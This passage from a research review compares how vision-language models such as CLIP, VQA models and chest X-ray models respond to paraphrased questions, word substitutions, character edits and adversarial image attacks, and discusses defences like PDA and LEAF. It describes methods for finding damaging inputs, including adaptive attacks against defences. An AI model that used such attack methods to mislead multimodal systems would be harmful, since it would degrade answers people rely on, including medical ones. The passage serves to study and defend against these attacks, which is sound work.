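These figures put limits on the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, which is how Guan and colleagues define attack success. That share is about 15% if the paraphrases corrected no wrong answers, and about 36% if every flip was between a right and a wrong answer. A flip rate of 37% could therefore correspond to an attack success rate less than half as high. Both limits are approximate because VQAv2 gives partial credit for some answers.

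Some of the flips may also have been justified. Four people compared 100 of the paraphrases with the original questions and on average judged 84% similar in meaning.

Tang and colleagues also attacked the image features that BUTD receives from an object detector. This lowered accuracy by 32.5 points, compared with 9.3 for the paraphrases, and the two together lowered it by 41.2. The sum of the separate drops is 41.8, so the two changes didn't reinforce each other. Training on both paraphrases and altered image features roughly halved the flip rate, to 18.8%.

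### Comparing search results

CLIP ranks images instead of answering questions, so there is no answer to flip. Schlegel and colleagues therefore compare the ranked lists that CLIP produces for different wordings of a caption. Their Paraphrase Ranking Stability Metric (PRSM) has a local and a global version. For m wordings $q_1$ to $q_m$, the local version is

$$\mathrm{PRSM}_{local} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i<j} \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}$$

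where $T_i$ is the set of the k highest-ranked images for wording $q_i$, and N = m(m − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of wordings. If two wordings share 64 of their top 100 images, that pair scores 0.64. Dividing by N averages the scores over all pairs, so three wordings with pair scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 get 0.7. The global version compares the complete lists:

$$\mathrm{PRSM}_{global} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i<j} \rho(L_i, L_j)$$

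Here $L_i$ is the complete ranked list for wording $q_i$, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and near 0 if their orders are unrelated.

The captions come from Social Counterfactuals, a dataset that varies the demographic attributes of the people shown. A typical caption is "A photo of a young female academic". Schlegel and colleagues reworded the captions in three ways, none of which took CLIP's response into account:

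- For free rewording, a language model wrote two paraphrases of each caption, with instructions to add nothing and leave nothing out. The researchers checked the paraphrases of 100 captions by hand.
- For prefix changes, they switched between "an image of", "a photo of", "a picture of" and no prefix.
- For attribute synonyms, GPT-5 supplied one synonym for each attribute, such as "young" or "female", and the researchers replaced one attribute or both.

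| Change in wording | Overlap in top 100 | Overlap in top 1,000 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rewording | 0.642 | 0.733 | 0.030 |
| "An image of" to "a picture of" | 0.891 | 0.925 | 0.024 |
| "An image of" to no prefix | 0.785 | 0.852 | 0.023 |
| Synonym for the first attribute | 0.699 | 0.772 | 0.021 |
| Synonym for the second attribute | 0.739 | 0.811 | 0.025 |
| Synonyms for both attributes | 0.631 | 0.726 | 0.023 |

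Replacing both attributes changes the top 100 images about as much as rewording the whole caption. Schlegel and colleagues concede that some synonyms may differ slightly in meaning, in which case different results would be appropriate. Leaving out the prefix replaces about 21 of the top 100, roughly twice as many as swapping one prefix for another, although the researchers describe CLIP as robust to leaving it out.

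PRSM measures the consistency of results, not their correctness. If the collection held 300 equally good pictures of young female academics, a new wording could replace a third of the top 100 without making the search worse. An overlap of 0.64 therefore doesn't imply a 36% failure rate.

The top-100 overlap differs little between captions about men and women. With free rewording, it is 0.688 for men and 0.669 for women. With synonyms for both attributes, it is 0.649 for men and 0.684 for women.

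### Are the rank correlations plausible?

The overall rank correlations are all below 0.04, which would mean that two wordings put the images in almost unrelated orders. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the top results are fairly stable while the ranking as a whole is fragile. They don't explain how both can be true, so the explanations below are inference.

Two lists can share 73% of their top 1,000 results and still have a rank correlation of only about 0.01 if their orders are unrelated everywhere else. This assumes that the collection of images is about as large as the 170,832 query-result pairs the study counts, so that the top 1,000 make up less than 1% of the list.

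It is hard to see how CLIP would produce such lists, though, because it ranks images by vector similarity. Two captions with nearly the same vector should get similar scores across the whole collection, including the poor matches. For "an image of" and "a picture of", the reported figures would require the two rankings to share 92.5% of their top thousand images but order the rest almost at random. The correlation is also lower for this small change than for free rewording, although the overlap is much higher.

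A calculation error could produce correlations near zero. Suppose one wording ranks four images in the order 7, 2, 9, 4 and another in the order 2, 7, 4, 9. Comparing the rank of each image gives a correlation of 0.6. If a program instead treats the image numbers as the data and compares them position by position, it gives −0.6. On a long list, this error could make similar rankings look unrelated after only slight shifts in position. Recomputing the correlations would show whether this happened. Until then, the overlaps are more reliable.

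### Chest X-ray questions

The largest of these studies concerns medicine, where a changed answer could affect a diagnosis. For *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. GPT-4 wrote five or six paraphrases of each question. GPT-5-mini then kept only those it judged would have the same yes/no answer as the original for every X-ray, which left 92,856. A second language model agreed with 91.6% of a sample of these judgments, but people did not formally review the paraphrases.

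They report flip rates from 3% to 37% across nine models, although their results table lists ten, including two fine-tuned versions of MedGemma-4B:

| Model | MIMIC-CXR (US) | PadChest (Spain) | VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | 3.3 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers fine-tuned | 4.2 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9 | not given | 12.4 |
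| MedGemma-27B | 10.6 | 17.8 | 12.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 11.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| CheXOne | 13.3 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| RadFM | 36.8 | 27.0 | not given |
| GPT-5-mini, hardest questions | 19.3 | 8.7 | 11.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hardest questions | 22.8 | not given | not given |

The last two rows aren't comparable with the others because Sadanandan and Behzadan tested these general-purpose models on the 500 questions that had produced the most flips across models. This selects for instability, just as keeping the paraphrases that fool a model does, so the rates probably overstate how often the two models would flip on typical questions.

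The text and the table also define the flip rate differently. In the text, it is the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the answer, while the table's heading labels the figures as per-paraphrase rates, meaning the share of individual paraphrases that change the answer. The range of 3% to 37% comes from the table so, going by the heading, it refers to the share of paraphrases.

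Other results for MedGemma-4B support the heading's description of the table's rates as per-paraphrase. When Sadanandan and Behzadan later tested ways to reduce flips, they reported starting rates of 15.6% on MIMIC-CXR and 42.4% on PadChest, compared with 6.7% and 13.1% in the table. Questions have an average of 2.7 paraphrases on MIMIC-CXR and 4.0 on PadChest. If each paraphrase flipped the answer independently at the table's rates, about 17% and 43% of questions would have at least one flip. These percentages are close to the later figures, which are therefore probably per-question rates.

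This isn't conclusive, because the later MIMIC-CXR test has 4,407 cases, more than the 3,266 questions in the finished benchmark. MedGemma-27B also doesn't fit the pattern. Its rate is 10.6% in the main table and 9.4% in a separate test on questions about whether a finding is present, whereas a per-question rate should normally be higher.

### Which rewordings change the answer

The flip rate depends strongly on the kind of paraphrase:

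| Kind of paraphrase | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "pneumothorax" to "collapsed lung" | 6–8% |
| Restructured sentence | active to passive voice | 10–15% |
| Changed framing | "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?" | 25–35% |

According to Sadanandan and Behzadan, the gap between these kinds of paraphrase is larger than the gap between most models. They excluded questions that reversed the meaning, such as "Is X absent?", from the changed-framing group. However, an appendix lists 16,714 "negation pattern" paraphrases in the final set. These may be the framing changes under another name, but if any reversed the question, a changed answer would be correct.

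Filtering by similarity wouldn't remove the paraphrases that change the answer, because their average cosine similarity to the original question is 0.966, compared with 0.969 for the other paraphrases.

Sadanandan and Behzadan studied MedGemma-4B's internal vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits them into simpler components. They examined 158 flips, cases where rewording a question changed the model's answer, and found one component that often changed sharply with the wording. Undoing that change restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. Switching the component off for all questions lowered the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%, but also lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Rewriting every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" lowered the flip rate to 12.4% without changing the model.

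It is unclear what the component represents. *PSF-Med* reports that it is nearly inactive for "Does this show X?" and concludes that it responds to formal language. But *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports strong activation for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and concludes that the component distinguishes questions about the presence of a finding from questions about ruling it out.

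### Stability without looking at the image

A model that answers "no" to every question about a collapsed lung has a flip rate of zero, because no paraphrase can change its answer, but it would miss every collapsed lung. More generally, a model can learn the usual answer to a type of question and give it regardless of the image. The less the image affects the answer, the more stable the model can look, as long as it recognizes each paraphrase as the same type of question.

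Training can produce this kind of stability by accident. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B only to give matching answers to paraphrases, it learned to answer "yes" to everything. They solved this by adding a second term to the loss that rewards correct answers:

$$L = L_{consistency} + \lambda L_{accuracy}$$

The consistency term is zero when rewording the question does not change the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", even if the model gives the same answer for every image. The accuracy term penalizes a constant answer whenever that answer is wrong. With both terms, the flip rate on 158 questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 82.3%.

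*PSF-Med* tests in two ways whether a model uses the image. The first test replaces the X-ray with a plain grey picture and counts how often the answer stays the same. The second replaces it with a different patient's X-ray and counts how often the answer changes.

| Model | Flip rate | Same answer with a grey picture | Changed answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
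| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B flips its answers least often and also depends least on the image, so its stability may come partly from default answers that don't depend on the image. But the three models don't show a consistent trade-off between stability and dependence on the image, because CheXagent flips most often and depends on the image less than MedGemma-4B. In the main table for the same dataset, MedGemma-27B flips more often than MedGemma-4B, so which of the two is more stable depends on the test.

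The image tests need a baseline too. If 20% of patients have a certain finding, two patients picked at random differ on it 32% of the time, so a perfect model would change its answer in only 32% of cases when the X-ray is swapped. *PSF-Med* gives no such baseline, so its figures are only a rough indication of how much each model uses the image.

Accurate models can still be unstable under paraphrase. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) describes a medical model that is 78.7% accurate on PadChest but changes 74% of its predictions when the wording changes. Fine-tuning lowered this flip rate to 13%. Flips were more common where the model's probabilities were less decisive, as one would expect if a small shift can change a close decision.

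### Everyday pictures

General-purpose models also change their answers when questions about everyday pictures are reworded. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) used a language model to rephrase questions from NaturalBench, a set of simple but difficult questions about photographs. They call a case stable only if every rephrasing produces the same answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open chat model, more than 60% of the cases were stable, and in the rest at least one rephrasing changed the answer. For example, the model answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

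The researchers also made harmless changes to the images, such as shifting them by a few pixels. About half of the cases were stable under both the rephrasings and the image changes. If each kind of change left 60% of cases stable and the two kinds of instability were unrelated, only 36% would be stable under both. Evidently, many of the cases that are sensitive to rephrasing are also sensitive to image changes.

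In the image results, flips also clustered strongly in some images. On average, 7% of the individual changes altered the model's answer, and 36% of the images had at least one altered answer. If flips had been independent across the 27 changes per image, about 86% of the images would have had at least one. The calculation for MedGemma-4B assumed independent flips, so its close match with the later rates may be partly a coincidence.

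Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, found that models were more stable under paraphrase on a simpler task. They showed models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour in eight ways, from "What color is the banana?" to "Identify the color of the banana." For each of 100 images, they checked whether the model gave a higher score to the colour in the picture or to the object's usual colour.

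Across three open models, a new wording gave the same result as the original in 93.9% of cases on average, and all eight wordings agreed for 81.7% of the images. Larger models were not always more stable. Average agreement with the original wording was 93% for Qwen2-VL-72B but only 80% for InternVL2-26B, which followed the picture much less often when the question began with "Can you tell me" or "Describe".

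### Rewording as a defence against image attacks

Rewording can also help a model resist an altered image. Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, propose a defence that works in three steps, named paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation:

1. A language model that doesn't receive the image writes five paraphrases of the user's question.
2. It splits each paraphrase into three simpler questions, for example about an object's presence, colour or position, and the vision-language model answers them.
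3. The language model combines the three answers into one answer per paraphrase, and a majority vote among the five decides the final answer.

The defence requires no training or access to the model's weights. Xu and colleagues tested it against PGD with a budget of 2/255 and report accuracy rather than attack success rates. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQA-v2 and ImageNet-D, a set of generated pictures of objects in unusual settings. SemanticSmooth votes over ten reworded prompts without breaking them into simpler questions, and FARE is the adversarially trained image encoder.

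| Defence | VQA-v2, no attack | VQA-v2, attacked | ImageNet-D, no attack | ImageNet-D, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 44.5 | 62.5 | 24.8 |
| SemanticSmooth, paraphrase only | 85.0 | 45.2 | 63.8 | 27.6 |
| FARE | 82.8 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 51.1 |
| PDA | 87.1 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 57.0 |

Assuming the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, its success rate on VQA-v2 falls from about 48% without a defence to 13% with PDA. Paraphrase alone has almost no effect, which suggests that the attacked model usually gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded. Most of the improvement must therefore come from splitting the question and combining the answers.

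A lighter version of PDA supports this. It skips the splitting but rewrites multiple-choice questions more freely, for instance by turning "jeans or T-shirt" into "lower body wear or upper body wear". In a separate test, this raised accuracy under attack from 26.8% to 57.0% on ImageNet-D, where the new options give the model something different to check, but only from 47.2% to 58.4% on VQA-v2.

PDA also improves accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-D pictures by 13 points, so part of its benefit is unrelated to attacks. Simple image processing achieves much of the rest. Compressing the altered pictures as JPEG files raises VQA-v2 accuracy to 68%, and making random changes to them raises it to 70%. Combining PDA with the random changes raises it to 80%. PDA increases the processing time per picture on the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds.

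Xu and colleagues also tried attacks designed to defeat PDA. These average the loss over many random paraphrases, decompositions or both, so that the altered image works against as many as possible. VQA-v2 accuracy with PDA stayed between 70% and 74%, but the attack that averaged over both lowered accuracy less than those that averaged over only one, so it may not have reached its full strength. The ordinary attack also looks weak, because even at 8/255 the undefended model kept 39% accuracy, while Malik and colleagues' attacks brought undefended chat models close to zero.

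Xu and colleagues tested commercial models on images altered using LLaVA. PDA raised VQA-v2 accuracy on these images from 81% to 90% for GPT-5, from 82% to 88% for Claude and from 76% to 86% for Gemini. The researchers give no accuracy for unaltered images, so it is unclear how much the attack had lowered accuracy before PDA was applied.

PDA may help less against attacks on the image encoder alone. Since the question doesn't affect the encoder's output, the language model would receive the same distorted features with every paraphrase and every simpler question. Xu and colleagues tested two such attacks, but without any defence, VQA-v2 accuracy was still 75% under AttackVLM and 79% under AnyAttack, and PDA added only four and two points respectively. They didn't test M-Attack, which misled commercial models far more often than AttackVLM did.

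## Comparing paraphrase with other perturbations

The attacks with the highest success rates change pixels, replace single words or do both, and none of them uses paraphrase. Guan and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that word substitution is more effective than rewording a sentence and harder to notice than misspelling. Yu and Rieser (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog*, point out that a spell checker can catch misspellings and that a reworded sentence may not keep its meaning. Neither study tests paraphrase against word substitution, so we can't tell from their success rates which does more damage. A direct comparison would need to apply both to the same captions and score the same model in the same way.

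### Text changes on one scale

In *Adapting Dual-encoder Vision-language Models for Paraphrased Retrieval*, Cheng, Shin and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on COCO-TP, an existing benchmark that alters COCO captions in 16 ways. The score is the sum of R@1, R@5 and R@10 for image retrieval and the same three for caption retrieval, so the maximum is 600. CLIP scores 361.8 with the original captions.

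| Change to the caption | CLIP's score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | 235.0 | 35.1% |
| Characters replaced | 236.7 | 34.6% |
| Characters swapped | 247.1 | 31.7% |
| Characters deleted | 249.6 | 31.0% |
| Characters inserted | 253.3 | 30.0% |
| Text-recognition errors | 294.4 | 18.6% |
| Synonyms | 313.3 | 13.4% |
| Words swapped | 319.2 | 11.8% |
| Words inserted | 330.1 | 8.8% |
| Words deleted | 332.4 | 8.1% |
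| Punctuation inserted | 344.2 | 4.9% |
| Passive voice | 348.7 | 3.6% |
| Back-translation | 350.9 | 3.0% |
| Casual style | 357.2 | 1.3% |
| Formal style | 357.9 | 1.1% |
| Active voice | 359.6 | 0.6% |

On average, character edits lower the score by 30%, changes to words and punctuation by 9%, and changes to whole sentences by 2%. For OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on public data, the drops are about 29%, 7% and 2%.

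The benchmark fixes the kinds of change in advance, which implies that nobody looked for the typo or synonym that would hurt CLIP most. The rows can therefore be compared with each other but not with attack success rates. The score is also a net figure, because searches that start to succeed after a change offset those that start to fail.

The ranking depends on how much of each caption changes, and Cheng and colleagues don't state how many characters or words each edit affects. A caption with a typo in every word would do worse than one with a single synonym. Some sentence-level edits may also change the caption very little. For example, the COCO caption "A large red and white bus on a city street" has no verb to put into the active voice. The back-translation results are probably a better guide to how much real paraphrase reduces performance than the rows for style and active voice.

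Synonyms lowered CLIP's performance more than four times as much as back-translation did, but in Sadanandan and Behzadan's chest X-ray questions, synonyms caused the fewest flips of any kind of paraphrase. The quality of the synonyms may explain part of this difference. Sadanandan and Behzadan discarded rewordings that could change the correct answer, whereas an automatic synonym can be wrong in context. Cheng and colleagues suspect that some synonyms had the wrong sense in a separate test, in which they averaged each search query's vector with those of three reworded versions. Automatic paraphrases raised R@5 from 35.8% to 36.7%, but dictionary synonyms lowered it to 34.8%.

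CLIP can return different images for a paraphrased caption even when recall falls only slightly. For another test, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite COCO captions with as many synonyms as possible, and kept 4,155 captions with a paraphrase that native English speakers judged identical in meaning. They then compared the top ten images for each caption and its paraphrase, dividing the number of images in both lists by the number in either. CLIP's average was 0.58 in a collection of 5,000 images and 0.43 in one of about 128,000, which correspond to roughly seven and six shared images out of ten.

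Rewording can therefore replace three or four of the top ten images while recall barely changes. The two tests use different paraphrases, which may explain some of the difference. But a large collection contains many images that suit a caption equally well, and recall counts only the one originally paired with it.

### What search adds

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly, and each paraphrase has a 7% chance of changing any answer. (MedGemma-4B's listed rate on the American X-rays is 6.7%.) An ordinary user asks one paraphrase of each question. An attacker has four paraphrases of each question, tries them all on the questions that the model gets right, and keeps any that makes the answer wrong. If the four chances are independent, the attacker succeeds on a share of

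$$1 - (1 - 0.07)^4 = 25.2\%$$

| | One paraphrase, chosen without the model | Any of four, chosen by trying them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that become wrong | 56 | 202 |
| Wrong answers that become correct | 14 | 0 |
| Accuracy afterwards | 75.8% | 59.8% |
| Share of correct answers lost | 7.0% | 25.2% |

Both columns have the same model and paraphrase quality. But a reader who took the 7% as a flip rate for paraphrase and the 25% as an attack success rate might conclude that the attack used a more damaging kind of text.

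A flip rate per question rises with the number of paraphrases tried, so it includes some of this effect. It also counts changes to answers that were wrong from the start, so it still isn't an attack success rate.

Real flips aren't independent. If the same 7% of questions flipped under every paraphrase, four attempts would still flip only 7%, whereas four attempts with no overlap would flip 28%. In the image tests by Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, counting a flip under any of 27 changes multiplied the flip rate by five, even though the flips overlapped heavily.

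Word-substitution attacks allow many more attempts. Guan and colleagues consider up to 48 substitutes per word. If each had an independent 7% chance of success, 48 attempts would succeed on 97% of questions, yet their one-word attack on ViLT succeeds on only 18.69%. Independent attempts with a 0.4% chance each would produce about the same result, but so would a small group of questions that fail under many substitutes. We therefore can't tell from the success rate alone how often an ordinary word change would alter an answer.

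Yu and Rieser provide some direct evidence on search. They attacked visual dialogue models, which answer questions about a picture during a conversation by ranking 100 candidate answers. The attack replaces a word in the latest question and succeeds if the correct answer no longer ranks first. Against the MCA-I-H model, it lowered R@1 by 9.6% when the attacker ranked the words by importance and by 7.6% when the word was picked at random.

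Choosing which word to replace, rather than picking one at random, thus adds only two percentage points. Visual-dialogue questions average 6.2 words, and the attack skips common words such as "is" and "what", so it often has few words to choose from. The comparison probably understates the effect of search as a whole, because the attacker appears to test substitutes for the random word too.

The number of queries may matter more. Yu and Rieser lowered MCA-I-H's R@1 by 9.6% with BERT-Attack, using about five queries per question, and by 13.8% with TextFooler, an attack that finds synonyms through word vectors, using about 20. But TextFooler also made worse substitutions, such as changing "flat screen" to "loft screen" and "their faces" to "their confront", so some of its extra success may come from questions that no longer make sense.

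### Do the altered questions keep their meaning?

An attack on a question reveals a mistake only if the original answer is still correct. Guan and colleagues asked five undergraduate volunteers, all native English speakers, to compare 1,000 questions with JMTFA's altered versions. The volunteers scored meaning and grammar from 0 to 1, and the researchers also calculated an automatic similarity score.

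| Model under attack | Meaning | Grammar | Automatic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| ViLT | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| VLE | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| VisualBERT | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Guan and colleagues conclude that the altered questions are "largely indistinguishable" from the originals, but the raters' scores are around the middle of the scale, which doesn't support this. The paper gives no scores from the same raters for harmless paraphrases, so we can't tell how a good rewording would score. The altered questions for LXMERT have the highest automatic similarity but the lowest human score for meaning, so the automatic measure may be a poor substitute for human judgment.

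Yu and Rieser's substitutions were rated much higher. Three crowdworkers rated each of 198 altered questions, giving averages of 3.52 out of 4 for meaning and 4.43 out of 5 for grammar. Both scales start at 1, so these are about 0.84 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The wording of the scales differs, but the gap is large. JMTFA may replace three words in a question of about six, whereas Yu and Rieser changed about one and required the substitute to be the same part of speech as the original.

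Many of their successful attacks made only trivial changes. About 35% switched between British and American usage, such as "color" and "colour", and another 20% switched between singular and plural. MCA-I-H answered "White" when asked for the color of a plane, but "Not sure" when the question used the British spelling. These cases are convincing evidence of fragility because nobody would expect the answer to change.

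Yu and Rieser also showed crowdworkers the picture and the altered question and asked whether the original answer was still right. The majority judged it right for 86.4% of the questions and wrong for 8.1%, with the rest uncertain. Counting only the cases where the original answer was judged right would leave about 171 of the 198 successes. Some of those changes in the model's answer may still be harmless, since a change from "No pets or people" to "No" also counts as a success.

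Neither Guan and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues report this check. Guan and colleagues' volunteers compared the questions with each other, and Yin and colleagues' crowdworkers judged the model's new answers against the original questions. It is therefore unclear how many of the text and joint successes in either study would still count as successes if the new answers were judged against the altered questions as written.

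### Similarity thresholds

Instead of human judges, researchers often rely on a minimum cosine similarity between the original and altered questions. Guan and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 and Yin and colleagues at 0.95. Yu and Rieser tested four thresholds on MCA-I-H:

| Threshold | Successful attacks | Share of 2,064 cases | A substitution that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 219 | 10.6% | "titled" to "untitled" |
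| 0.3 | 215 | 10.4% | "buildings" to "houses" |
| 0.5 | 198 | 9.6% | "fireplace" to "furnace" |
| 0.7 | 135 | 6.5% | "large" to "big" |

Raising the similarity threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 removes only 21 successes, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 removes 63, so a threshold of 0.5 hardly restricts this attack. Adding an automatic grammar check at 0.5 removes another eight successes. Without a similarity filter, the attack can change "Are they indoors?" to "Are they outdoors?", which reverses the question even though the new word is the same part of speech.

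(The success counts may include answers that were wrong from the start. At the 0.5 threshold, R@1 falls from 50.0% to 45.2%, which would be about 99 of 2,064 cases if both figures cover the same questions.)

Yin and colleagues calculate similarity with the same sentence encoder as Yu and Rieser, so their thresholds can be compared directly. The questions that Yu and Rieser altered have an average similarity of about 0.75, and most would probably fail the stricter limit of 0.95. Questions that meet this limit can still be flawed. Yin and colleagues' examples include "What material is the table make of?", which is ungrammatical but clear, and a change from "small" to "cute", which alters the meaning.

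Both studies report a one-word attack on ViLT with VQAv2 questions, and both count only answers that were correct before the attack. Yin and colleagues report a success rate of 17.24% and Guan and colleagues report 18.69%, which are surprisingly close given the different similarity thresholds. The attacks also differ in how they rank words and select substitutes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the threshold's effect. When Guan and colleagues allow three words to be changed, their rate rises to 50.95%, so the number of words may matter more than the similarity threshold.

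A similarity threshold based on text alone cannot account for the picture. Yu and Rieser's crowdworkers rated the similarity of "Is the fireplace lit?" and "Is the furnace lit?" at 2.33 out of 4, but at only 1.67 when they were also shown a picture of a living room. Sadanandan and Behzadan's filter is closer to the right test because it checks whether the correct answer could change for any X-ray, but a language model made that judgment.

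### Text encoders trained to resist typos

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained CLIP's text encoder to resist character edits. They avoided word substitution because it often changes the meaning, and they cite a study in which 56.5% of such attacks did so. Their method, LEAF, adapts the training behind FARE, the robust image encoder, to text:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{x_{t,i}'} \left\lVert E_{CLIP}(x_{t,i}) - E_\theta(x_{t,i}') \right\rVert^2$$

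$E_{CLIP}$ is the original text encoder and $E_\theta$ is the one being trained. For each caption $x_{t,i}$, the inner maximization is over altered versions $x_{t,i}'$, to find the one whose $E_\theta$ vector is furthest from the $E_{CLIP}$ vector of the unaltered caption. Training then reduces that distance. The altered version may differ by one character, but the edit must not create a new English word, as changing "cat" to "car" would.

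To find a damaging edit quickly, the method tries inserting a space at 50 random positions and keeps the position that harms the model's performance most. It then tries 50 random characters there. The search also helps in training. On a news topic classification task, training with random edits raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, while training with edits found by the search raised it by 18.7 points.

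Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested retrieval with 1,000 COCO captions. The attacker changes one or two characters to move the caption's vector towards that of an unrelated sentence, such as "This is an image of a pyramid". The table shows R@1, the share of captions for which the right image ranks first.

| CLIP version | No attack | One character | Two characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, ordinary | 49.11 | 37.31 | 30.66 |
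| ViT-L/14, robust | 48.71 | 45.06 | 40.22 |
| ViT-H/14, ordinary | 58.64 | 47.81 | 39.26 |
| ViT-H/14, robust | 56.80 | 52.97 | 49.31 |
| ViT-g/14, ordinary | 60.64 | 47.93 | 37.51 |
| ViT-g/14, robust | 55.98 | 52.30 | 48.71 |

When one well-chosen character is changed, the ordinary models lose 18% to 24% of their R@1 and the robust models lose about 7%. On unaltered captions, the largest robust model scores almost five points lower than its ordinary version. The robust models also have a hardened image encoder, so the text training may not be responsible for that drop.

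The main experiments on this encoder test character edits, and the researchers list word-level robustness as unstudied. The training objective gives little reason to expect better results on paraphrase. Suppose CLIP represents "kid" and "child" with rather different vectors. LEAF trains the encoder to represent a misspelled "kid" like CLIP's "kid" and a misspelled "child" like CLIP's "child", but nothing in the loss brings the two words closer together.

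Cheng and colleagues started from paraphrase instead. They took a language model already trained on a large amount of text, froze its weights, and added trainable layers to match its output with images. They compared the result with OpenCLIP, which had the same image-text training data:

| Measure | OpenCLIP | Frozen language model |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ten overlap for paraphrases, larger collection | 0.425 | 0.508 |
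| Average fall under character edits | 29% | 20% |
| Fall under synonyms | 13.2% | 10.0% |
| Fall under back-translation | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| R@5 on unaltered COCO captions | 60.9 | 60.0 |

The new encoder gives more consistent results for paraphrases and also handles typos better, although it wasn't designed for them. It does slightly worse under back-translation, so consistent rankings and stable recall don't necessarily improve together. In a smaller experiment, training the language model instead of freezing it removed almost all of the encoder's advantage on paraphrases, probably because the language model lost part of what it had learned from text.

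### Comparisons that the figures allow

On COCO, the benchmark's character edits lower CLIP's recall far more than its sentence-level rewordings do when neither is selected by a search. These results don't show what would happen if an attacker chose the most damaging paraphrase, or whether character edits would also do more harm than rewordings in question answering.

The closest comparison for image attacks comes from Tang and colleagues' 2020 study, where attacking the image features lowered the same model's accuracy more than three times as much as paraphrase did. Part of the difference may again come from optimization, since the attack was optimized against the model while the paraphrases were chosen without using it.

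The gap between JMTFA's joint success rates of 73% to 88% on VQAv2 and *PSF-Med*'s flip rates of 3% to 37% is very weak evidence about paraphrase. The models, questions and denominators differ, JMTFA also changes the image, and only JMTFA searches for inputs that make the model fail. Choosing other figures can even reverse the order. The flip rate of about 37% in Tang and colleagues' study is higher than the success rate of Guan and colleagues' one-word attack on any model, but this doesn't show that paraphrase is stronger, because the models and denominators differ here too.

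None of these studies ran the experiment that would settle how paraphrase compares with other text perturbations. Researchers could take 1,000 VQAv2 questions that ViLT answers correctly and write four misspelled versions of each, four with one word replaced and four paraphrases, all without checking ViLT's answers. For each type of change, they would report how often a single version makes the answer wrong and how often at least one of the four does. The first rate would allow a direct comparison of the three types, and the difference between the two rates would show how much choosing among four attempts raises the success rate.

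Raters would need to see each altered question with its picture and decide whether the original answer still fits, without knowing how ViLT responded. Only the versions that changed ViLT's answer affect the success rate. If 7% of the 12,000 versions did so, raters would judge those 840, plus a similar number that left the answer unchanged so that they couldn't guess which were which. With 1,000 questions, a success rate of 25% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, precise enough to detect moderate differences between the three kinds of change.

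Adding image attacks to this design is harder, because no number of gradient steps corresponds to one rewording. Researchers could use the same questions and the same denominator for each success rate, ask people how noticeable each change is, and compare success rates for changes that are about equally noticeable.
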